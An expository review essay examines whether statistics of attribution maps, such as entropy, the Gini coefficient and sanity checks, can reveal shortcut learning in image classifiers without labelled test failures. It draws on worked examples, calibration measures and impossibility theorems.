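# Can statistics of attribution maps reveal shortcut learning without labelled test failures?

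## Shortcuts, attribution maps and warnings that need no labels

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels or regions, and software can overlay the scores on the image in colour, so the maps are also called heatmaps or saliency maps. People mostly read them one at a time to see why a model gave a particular answer. A program can also compute a statistic from each map, such as how widely the scores spread or how much they move when the input changes slightly, and an unusual value serves as a warning that the model may be unsound. Much of the appeal is that this seems to require no labelled test failures, meaning examples with a known right answer that the model has already been seen to get wrong.

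### A fault that the test set hides

In *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a December 2022 interactive article from Google PAIR, Astrid Bertrand, Adam Pearce and Nithum Thain trained two classifiers to tell cats from dogs. They trained one on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs in which every cat picture had a watermark in the corner. The two classifiers were hard to tell apart on a test set of 50 images. On a different collection without watermarks, the model trained with watermarks classified almost every image as a dog.

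The 50 test images did not reveal the fault because the cats in them carried the same watermark. A rule that recognises cats and a rule that recognises watermarks give the same answers on such images, so they have the same accuracy. More test images of the same sort would not have helped, because the two rules disagree only on a cat without a watermark or a dog with one, and the test set held neither. The example is contrived, but Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found the same fault in a public benchmark, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag (*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, 2019).

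A toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the point more generally. The training images showed stars only in the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on data from the training distribution could tell these rules apart. A small fully connected network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved.

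A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an incidental correlation changes. The watermark is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but has no lasting connection to the task. The animal's shape is a core feature, whose relation to the label holds in both training and use. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, exposes the shortcut only if it changes the correlation between watermark and label. If the photographs became a little darker but kept their watermarks, the watermark model might still score well.

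*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow verbal instructions, defines shortcut learning formally. Let $T$ be the instructed task, $U$ the visual information the task requires, $Z$ an irrelevant visual cue and $A$ the action. In training, the task and cue are correlated, so their mutual information $I_{\text{train}}(T;Z)$ is above zero. The intended policy chooses $A$ from $U$ and $T$, while the shortcut policy chooses it from $U$ and $Z$ and largely ignores the instruction. An ordinary test keeps the training pairs of task and cue, while an out-of-distribution test pairs tasks with cues from other tasks. The shortcut rate is the share of these re-paired trials in which the robot attempts the cue's task. This is a clean measurement, but building the out-of-distribution test requires knowing $Z$ beforehand. Warnings from attribution maps are meant for cases where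 $Z$ is unknown.

Any statistic computed from a model and its inputs can at most describe what the model relies on, and someone still has to judge whether it should. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious relative to a task. In its running example, a network sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds by looking at the background. This is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but the right approach if the task is to classify by habitat. Two people could therefore get identical attribution maps from the same network and pictures and reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong.

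A designer also cannot rule out a shortcut by checking that the core feature is the better predictor. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two hidden features and varied how well each predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it (its "availability"). The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. When the shortcut feature was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude in the input, nonlinear networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models were relatively free of it.

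### Confidence and calibration

Classifiers usually return a confidence with each answer, and calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

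where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure the departure from this ideal, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ their accuracy and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence. Suppose 400 of 1,000 predictions fall in the top bin, with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85. That bin adds 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 to the total.

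Computing ECE requires labels because its accuracy term depends on the right answers. Even with labels, ECE is only a rough measure. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the binned estimate as biased, prone to overstating the error, and dependent on the number of bins. Small differences in ECE between two models may therefore be unreliable.

Calibration and freedom from shortcuts are separate properties, so good calibration on familiar data is no evidence against a shortcut. For example, an idealised model that relies on a watermark and is always fully confident has an ECE of 0 on watermarked test images, because it is always right. On a watermark-free set of half cats and half dogs, it answers "dog" every time, is right half the time, and has an ECE of 0.5.

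The usual direction of miscalibration has also changed as models have changed. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current vision models tend to be underconfident and stay better calibrated under distribution shift, with lower ECE on real-world shifts than on familiar data. This can happen when accuracy starts above confidence and then drops, which narrows the gap while the model gets worse. Other systems still become badly miscalibrated under shift. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies a probe, a small classifier on top of a frozen video-language model, that signals when the model has seen enough of a video to answer. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 in domain and 0.81 on an external benchmark, and fixing this required labels from the new domain.

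### How the main attribution methods work

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class on input $x$, and $x_i$ is one part of the input. The following methods each give every part a score, but these scores measure different things.

Occlusion covers part of the input and records how far $f$ falls. Covering the bottom left corner of a watermarked cat image changes the watermark model's answer, which is direct evidence that the model uses that region. The method must run the model again for every patch. Google PAIR also found that occlusion with smaller patches no longer highlighted the corner, because covering one small piece leaves the rest of the watermark visible.

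The input gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, often taken as an absolute value, measures how much the score would change if pixel $x_i$ changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of $x$.

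Integrated Gradients, which the same three researchers introduced, avoids the problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice the integral takes between 20 and 300 calls to the model.

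Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. The total stays constant across layers, so the scores at the input sum to $f(x)$. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method on the horse pictures.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The result is a low-resolution map of regions, and its scores do not generally sum to the output.

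Shapley values come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. Exact computation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so practitioners approximate it by sampling. They must also choose what to substitute for the features not yet added.

These choices can greatly change statistics computed from maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their smallest example is the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives the second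 feature everything with a baseline of (1, 0). Attribution entropy, which is high when scores are spread out, therefore moves from its highest possible value to its lowest with no change in the model or the input. Entropies from different methods or baselines are not comparable, so a threshold for one will not carry over to another.

Maps can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to whether the model is sound. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites earlier work in which tiny changes to an input drastically altered gradient-based maps while the prediction stayed the same.

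An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but that is often not enough to reveal a shortcut. Google PAIR's article includes a classifier that relied on the animal's colour. Its maps highlighted the face and body, as one would hope from a sound model. For another model in the article, only half the cat pictures in the training set had a watermark. The model misclassified many cats without one, probably because the watermark was missing, yet very few of the maps for those pictures highlighted the empty corner where it would have been.

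### Three different warnings

People who propose a warning based on attribution maps may be making any of three claims. A shortcut warning means that a model uses a shortcut. An error warning means that a particular prediction is probably wrong. A shift warning means that a body of new data changes how the model behaves.

When the watermark model classifies a watermarked cat, a shortcut warning would be correct but an error warning would be false, because the model's answer is right. On a cat without a watermark, both warnings would be correct. A sound model can still misread a blurred photograph, which calls for only an error warning. If a new camera places the animals off-centre, the maps will move with them, but accuracy may not change. Evidence that a signal supports one claim is therefore weak evidence, at best, for the other two.

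Studies commonly score a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a random faulty case above a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, 10 wrong predictions and 90 right ones form 900 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, and a detector that scores the wrong one higher in 720 of them has an AUROC of 0.8. A case is a single prediction for an error warning, a batch or stream of data for a shift warning, and a whole model for a shortcut warning. An experiment with four models and ten thousand images therefore has plenty of cases for testing an error warning but only four for testing a shortcut warning.

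AUROC also doesn't determine the alarm threshold, because it depends only on the ranking. Choosing the threshold can be the harder part. In *Have I Seen Enough?* the probe's accuracy on the external benchmark was 0.14 at the threshold carried over from the original data and 0.87 at a threshold chosen on the new data.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines the limits of unlabelled data in a related problem, giving each input a set of candidate classes that is reliable for every class separately. A method without labels may be justified if someone has verified what kind of shift is taking place. If the shift can take any form, unlabelled inputs can show how the features have moved, but certifying reliability requires a labelled sample of the new data. The result does not cover attribution maps directly. However, a map is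 computed from the model and the unlabelled input, so the result makes a general promise of label-free error warnings under arbitrary shift hard to believe.

### What a method has to know

"Label-free" here means only that a signal does not require labelled test failures. It may still depend on a lot of other information, and authors do not always say so. Google PAIR's article measures how well a map flags the watermark by taking the 0.5% of pixels with the highest gradients and counting how many lie inside a rectangle around the watermark, so it requires the rectangle but no labelled failures. Ghitu and colleagues train models with masks that mark the irrelevant parts of an input. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) turns maps into rankings of image regions across a whole dataset, and its experiments start from a suspected shortcut specified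 in advance, such as the patient's sex in chest X-rays. Requirements also vary among detectors for backdoors, which are shortcuts that an attacker plants through a hidden trigger in the training data. The 2024 survey notes that some detectors need the size of the trigger, while others need many clean images or several trained models.

Methods called "unsupervised" can also use labels. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, group images by the network's internal representations. Either a person or an automatic procedure then picks out the group that contains the shortcut. The automatic procedure looks for a group dominated by one class, where the model is confidently right on that class and confidently wrong on the rest. It measures this with Brier scores, the squared gap between predicted probability and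 actual outcome, so it uses labelled errors.

The table sorts methods by what they take in, including anything their designers used to set a threshold.

| What the method needs | Example | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model and unlabelled inputs | The entropy of each new input's map | That the number means the same for this model and task as where researchers tested it |
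| Reference models: comparable models believed free of the fault | A comparison of a suspect model's maps with those of a normal model | That the reference models lack the same shortcut |
| Trusted data: inputs on which the model's behaviour is believed sound | A backdoor detector that needs many clean images | That the spurious feature is absent from the trusted data |
| Masks or knowledge of the shortcut | The watermark rectangle of Google PAIR; the masks of Ghitu and colleagues | That the list of suspects is complete |
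| Labelled errors | The automatic selection step of Kuhn and colleagues | That future errors resemble the labelled ones |

Trusted data need particular care. Every cat in the 50 test images carried a watermark, so if those images had been the baseline for normal behaviour, maps that highlighted the corner would have counted as normal. A shortcut warning based on that baseline would not have gone off for as long as the watermarks lasted. A shift warning might have gone off once cats without watermarks arrived, but the baseline also included dogs without watermarks. The model answers "dog" to both, so the new maps might have resembled maps already in the baseline.

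## What entropy and concentration can reveal in principle

The simplest statistics of an attribution map describe how widely its scores spread over the input. For attribution entropy, take the absolute score of each of the map's $N$ parts and divide it by the total, so that the resulting shares $p_1,\dots,p_N$ sum to one. The normalized entropy is then

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ln p_i ,$$

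where a part with no score contributes zero. $H$ is 0 when one part holds the whole score and 1 when all parts hold equal shares.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures concentration and so runs the other way. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(N)}$, and compute

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2i-N-1)\,v_{(i)}}{N\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_{(i)}} .$$

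Equal scores give 0, and a single non-zero score gives $1-1/N$.

Neither entropy nor the Gini coefficient depends on where the scores sit in the map. Entropy adds up one term per share, in any order, and the Gini coefficient begins by sorting the scores. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels turns it into speckle but leaves both values unchanged, as Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

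### Four maps on a small grid

Suppose four models each use a different feature to identify the species of bird in a photograph, and a 4 × 4 grid divides each photograph into 16 cells. If a map has equal scores on $k$ cells and zero elsewhere, then $H=\ln k/\ln 16$ and $G=1-k/16$.

| Feature the model uses | Kind of feature | Cells | Entropy $H$ | Gini $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Spurious | 2 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
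| Beak | Core | 2 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Whole bird, in a close-up | Core | 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Background, behind a more distant bird | Spurious | 12 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

An alarm for low entropy would flag the watermark model, but it would also flag the sound beak model and miss the background model. An alarm for high entropy, with a threshold between 0.75 and 0.90, would flag the background model but miss the watermark model. Accepting only maps with entropy between a lower and an upper limit would catch both shortcuts but still reject the beak model. The watermark and beak maps have the same entropy and concentration, so no rule based on these two numbers alone can accept one and reject the other.

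A person could easily interpret the four maps because they could see where the scores lie and would know what a beak is. A program needs a mask or a list of suspect regions to do the same, which is the kind of information a label-free statistic was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The measure and the resolution both matter

Entropy and the Gini coefficient rank the four maps in the same order only because the non-zero scores within each map are equal. A fifth map could give half its score to one cell and spread the rest evenly over the other 15. Its entropy would be 0.74 and its Gini coefficient would be 0.44. It would be slightly more concentrated than the whole-bird map by entropy but less concentrated by the Gini coefficient.

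Entropy and the Gini coefficient can also rank attribution methods differently on real networks. Myana and colleagues propose ERIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that keeps the pixel weights close to uniform unless the local gradients are large. In an appendix, they compare several concentration measures over six attribution methods and six image classifiers. By normalized entropy, ERIG produced the most concentrated maps on all six networks. By the Gini coefficient, IDGI, which weights pixels by their squared gradients, came first on five of the six. Myana and colleagues explain that IDGI's maps have a few extremely large values surrounded by fine-grained noise, whereas ERIG's have little background noise and no such peaks.

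The appendix reports entropy for an 8-bit greyscale rendering of each map and the Gini coefficient for a different rendering, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement. For ordinary Integrated Gradients on the ResNet101 network, it gives an entropy of 0.998 and a Gini coefficient of 0.70. A single map of about 50,000 pixels could not have both values, because an entropy that high forces the Gini coefficient below about 0.24. Readers therefore need to know both the rendering and the formula to compare published values.

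In the same comparison, ERIG and IDGI had the two lowest entropies on every network, yet ERIG's maps overlapped most with the outlines of the objects and IDGI's overlapped least. The choice of method also affected entropy far more than the choice of network. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gave values between 0.997 and 0.998 on all six networks, while switching methods on ResNet101 moved the value from 0.998 to 0.87. An auditor comparing models by the entropy of Integrated Gradients maps rendered this way would therefore be looking for differences in the third decimal place.

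Entropy also depends on how finely the grid divides the image. A map spread evenly over an eighth of the image has $H=1-\ln 8/\ln N$, which is 0.25 on 16 cells and about 0.81 on a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, even though the watermark covers the same area. The Gini coefficient is 0.875 on both grids.

Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*. They compared CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with four variants fine-tuned to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. They used occlusion to map which regions of a picture mattered for matching it to the brain activity of someone who had viewed it. At full resolution, the average normalized entropy was about 0.99 for every model. They then coarsened the maps by keeping only the highest score in each neighbourhood. As the maps became coarser, entropy fell for the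 four variants but stayed roughly level for standard CLIP. The Gini coefficient showed a similar contrast.

The maps differed greatly in ways that the full-resolution entropies did not show. The top 1% of pixels for each variant barely overlapped with the top 1% for standard CLIP, with an average intersection over union below 0.1. Even so, Bok and colleagues did not conclude that standard CLIP relied on spurious features. Some of its maps gave noticeable weight to backgrounds, but the researchers found no clear statistical evidence of a general tendency, and people may use context too.

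### Spuriousness is a relation to future data

A statistic that took position into account could tell the watermark from the beak. It would still face a harder problem, which is that a feature is not spurious because of anything in the model. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes this explicit in its definition. Split the input into $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and let $y$ be the label. Then

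$$z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ under } \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}},\qquad z_{\text{spurious}}\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ under } \mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}},$$

where $\perp$ means statistical independence. In training, the spurious feature carries information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, and in deployment it carries none. The definition requires two distributions, and the second one lies in the future when the developer trains the model.

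An attribution method computes a map from the model, an input and settings such as the baseline. Entropy, the Gini coefficient and any other statistic of the map are calculated from the map alone, so no step uses the deployment distribution.

Suppose two customers buy the watermark model from the previous section. One is the studio that took the training photographs, which stamps every cat picture and will continue to do so. The other is an animal shelter whose pictures have no stamps. Both have the same model and the same test images, so they get the same maps and statistics. A detector that uses only those maps must therefore give both the same result. That result will be wrong for one of them, either as a false alarm for the studio, where the model will work, or as a missed failure for the shelter, where it won't.

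The shelter's own photographs may produce different maps, and comparing these with the old maps could warn of a distribution shift. But this comparison needs data from the new setting, and the shelter cannot use it to learn before the purchase that the model is unsuitable.

Even if this definition is too narrow, broadening it would not let a map settle whether a correlation is spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of how researchers use the term, found four grounds for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalize to unseen data, a person would not use it, or it is socially or ethically harmful. Only the second is about future data, but the other three also compare the correlation with something outside the model, namely the task, human practice or a moral standard.

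*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, comes closer to testing the model itself. It accepts that context often helps, and defines a spurious feature as harmful if the feature alone can trigger a class when the object is absent. A tester can check this by showing a bird classifier a background with no bird in it. The tester must still know which part of the picture is the object and which is context, and must construct images that separate the two.

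Unusual entropy would still be evidence of a fault, though not proof, if most of the shortcuts that networks learn in practice produced a recognisable kind of map.

### Do simple shortcuts leave a typical trace?

There is some reason to expect such a regularity, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions rather than complex ones (simplicity bias), and many shortcuts are simpler than the rules they replace. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks learned from collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph. A network with the standard ReLU activation function relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. Changing the activation function shifted how much networks relied on each half of the collage, so the bias is not an unavoidable effect of the training algorithm.

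*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows theoretically that, in a simplified network, the part that handles the spurious feature learns faster early in training if that feature is common enough and stronger than the core feature.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference through description length. They treat learning as a search for the hypothesis $h$ that minimises

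$$L(h)+L(D\mid h),$$

the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the data $D$ given the rule. Suppose a shortcut is right on 90% of the training examples and a core rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes costs about 0.47 bits per example, so the core rule becomes the cheaper choice after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes more than 12,000. If every cat in the training data has a watermark, the shortcut makes no mistakes and more data of the same kind never favours the core rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor.

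Simplicity bias is well supported, but a short rule can involve many pixels. For example, "Is the background mostly green?" is a short rule about twelve cells. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links the simplicity of a spurious feature to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. For $k$ pixels of unit variance that always rise and fall together, this eigenvalue is $k$. By this standard, a uniform background over twelve cells is at least as simple as a mark on two cells.

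Experiments suggest that networks often favour large features. Hermann and colleagues made images containing a circle and a square, whose colours each gave a clue to the label. ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger object, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. In photographs of birds against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks more accurate on birds whose background suggested the wrong label. A preference for large features would raise attribution entropy, whereas reliance on a watermark in the corner would lower it. Simplicity therefore gives no general reason to flag only high or only low entropy.

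Core features can also be simple. A model that sorts lemons from limes by colour uses a very simple but valid rule.

The reply works better in a narrow setting, such as when an auditor knows that the likely shortcuts in a hospital's X-rays are small printed markers and that the disease affects a large part of the lung. Low entropy would then be a reasonable warning of shortcut learning, but the method would require prior knowledge of the size of both the spurious and the core features.

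### Useful features that do not predict the label

A sound model can also give weight to a feature with no statistical relation to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with two measurements. The label $z$ is either −1 or 1. The first measurement contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains only the noise:

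$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta .$$

$x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $z$, but a linear model with weights 1 and −1 recovers $z$ exactly, because $x_1-x_2=z$. For example, if $z=1$ and $\eta=3$, then $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$, and the model returns 1.

The absolute gradients of this model are 1 and 1, so its map has the highest possible entropy, $H=1$. A model that used only $x_1$ would have gradients 1 and 0, so its entropy would be 0. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, this second model is right only about 84% of the time. An auditor who preferred the concentrated map because it left out the irrelevant feature would choose the worse model.

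The suppressor can get the larger weight. When the noise in the two measurements has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the ratio of the best weights is $w_2/w_1=-c\,s_1/s_2$. If $c$ is 0.8 and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the weight of $x_1$, the only feature that predicts the label.

Something similar can happen in images. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which watermarks received high attribution whatever their role in training. It describes a watermark that is equally common in both classes but covers part of the object. A good model may have to take account of the watermark to subtract it from the object underneath.

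Wilming and colleagues worked out that, in the two-measurement problem, gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) and SHAP (a common approximation to Shapley values) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Layer-wise relevance propagation does too, because its scores reduce to the weights for linear models (*Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2024).

Some methods gave the suppressor exactly zero because they use the statistics of the data as well as the model. One, the linear activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, $\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,f)=1$ and $\operatorname{Cov}(x_2,f)=0$. This method needs a sample of typical inputs but no labels.

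The score of zero is open to dispute. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), lists the features related to the label (here only $x_1$) separately from those that influence the model ($x_1$ and $x_2$). A scientist looking for signs of a disease wants the features related to the label, but someone worried about failures needs all the features that influence the model, because any of them can make it fail.

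Suppose someone moves the second sensor after training, and it now picks up independent noise $\eta'$ of the same size. The model then computes $z+\eta-\eta'$ and is right only 76% of the time, which is worse than using $x_1$ alone. Under the earlier definition, $x_2$ has become a spurious feature, because it carried information in training that it no longer carries. The gradient map is still 1 and −1, as it was when the model was perfect. An activation pattern computed on the training inputs would not have shown the model's dependence on $x_2$ at all.

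### What the impossibility theorems prove

Correlated features cause a further difficulty when two of them carry the same information. Let $x_1$ represent an animal's shape and $x_2$ a watermark, and suppose that $x_1=x_2$ throughout the training data. Every model of the form

$$f(x)=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2,\qquad 0\le a\le 1,$$

makes the same predictions on those data. At $a=1$ the model uses only the shape and at $a=0$ only the watermark, and the entropy of the gradient map is 0 in both cases. It is also the same, about 0.47, at $a=0.9$ and $a=0.1$. In this example entropy measures how evenly the model divides its reliance between the two features, and nothing about which one it relies on more.

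Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of others, no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete (ordering every pair) at once. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The ranking of a collinear pair is effectively random. They propose averaging SHAP scores over several trained models, which makes the explanation more stable, but an auditor who wants to know whether one particular model uses the watermark needs that model's score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a related impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features together.

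*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem, which arises even with one feature. It proves that complete and linear attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves around an input. This holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. Completeness again means that the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

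Two models can have the same attribution score but respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose each model has one feature, with baseline $x'=0$ and input $x=1$. Model A rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B climbs from 0 to 2 at $x=0.9$ and then falls steeply, passing through 1 at $x=1$. Completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1)-f(0)=1$ in both models, yet a small increase in $x$ would raise A's output and lower B's. No statistic computed from this score alone, including its entropy, can tell the two models apart.

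The theorem needs a model class flexible enough to contain functions like B, which bend between the baseline and the input, so it does not apply to a class of purely linear models. It is also a worst-case result, which establishes that misleading models exist in the class but does not establish how often training produces one. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also obtained results close to chance in experiments.

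The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete. In the example, the gradient at $x=1$ is positive for A and negative for B, which correctly describes how each function responds to very small changes. The example also considers only one input at a time. Scores computed at many points between 0 and 1 would trace out both functions and show the difference, so the argument does not directly extend to statistics pooled across a dataset.

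Bilodeau and colleagues discuss shortcut detection as one application, but they use "spurious" to mean only that the model's output is sensitive to a feature. Sensitivity doesn't show whether the feature will keep its relation to the label, as the studio and the shelter illustrate. To test for sensitivity, they recommend repeatedly changing the feature, running the model again and recording what happens to the output. This requires no labels or attribution map, but the tester must already suspect the watermark.

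## Sanity checks: do attribution maps reflect what the model has learned?

A statistic computed from attribution maps can reveal shortcut learning only if the maps depend on what the model has learned, which is not guaranteed. An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces images that look much like attribution maps without using a model. If an attribution method worked like an edge detector, the entropy of its maps would depend only on the photographs, so a classifier that relies on a watermark would get the same value as a sound one.

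### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the weight test, they computed maps for the same image before and after replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. A method that depends on the model should give two very different maps. They randomized the network gradually from the output layer down, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs. They also randomized single layers and left the rest intact. They compared maps mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

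For the label test, a network was trained on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. If its attribution maps resemble those of a network trained on the true labels, the attribution method is insensitive to the relation between images and labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed; it computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

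Integrated Gradients and the simpler method of multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value both gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The correlation between the original and randomized maps stayed high for absolute scores, but for signed scores it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Attribution entropy and the Gini coefficient ignore signs, so label-free warnings based on them leave out the part of these maps that responded most clearly to the weights.

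The input image accounts for much of what stayed the same. Suppose 12 of the 16 cells in an image's 4 × 4 grid are black (value 0). With a black baseline, both methods score those 12 cells zero whatever the weights are. The entropy therefore cannot exceed $\ln 4/\ln 16=0.5$, whether the network is random, a sound classifier or a shortcut classifier.

The architecture also contributes. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby outputs are positive. That pattern is constant within a uniform area and changes at an edge, and so does the gradient. Plain gradients therefore trace edges in this network even if the filter is random.

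Passing both tests is only weak evidence that an attribution method can warn of shortcuts, because the tests compare the trained network with one that has learned nothing useful. A classifier that relies on a watermark has learned a good deal, so its maps should differ from a random network's about as much as a sound classifier's do.

### Disputes over the weight test

Failing the weight test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it. A trained network's map should also highlight it, because the digit determines the label. The two maps can then be similar even if the attribution method works perfectly.

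In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the comparison over the tasks $t$ that a given image $x$ could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \bigl(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr)\,P(T=t\mid X=x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ a random network. The original test used only natural tasks such as naming the digit.

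Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the joined pictures it highlighted the photograph that determined the label. The evidence is example images judged by eye, and it covers only plain gradients and guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, not that guided backpropagation is reliable.

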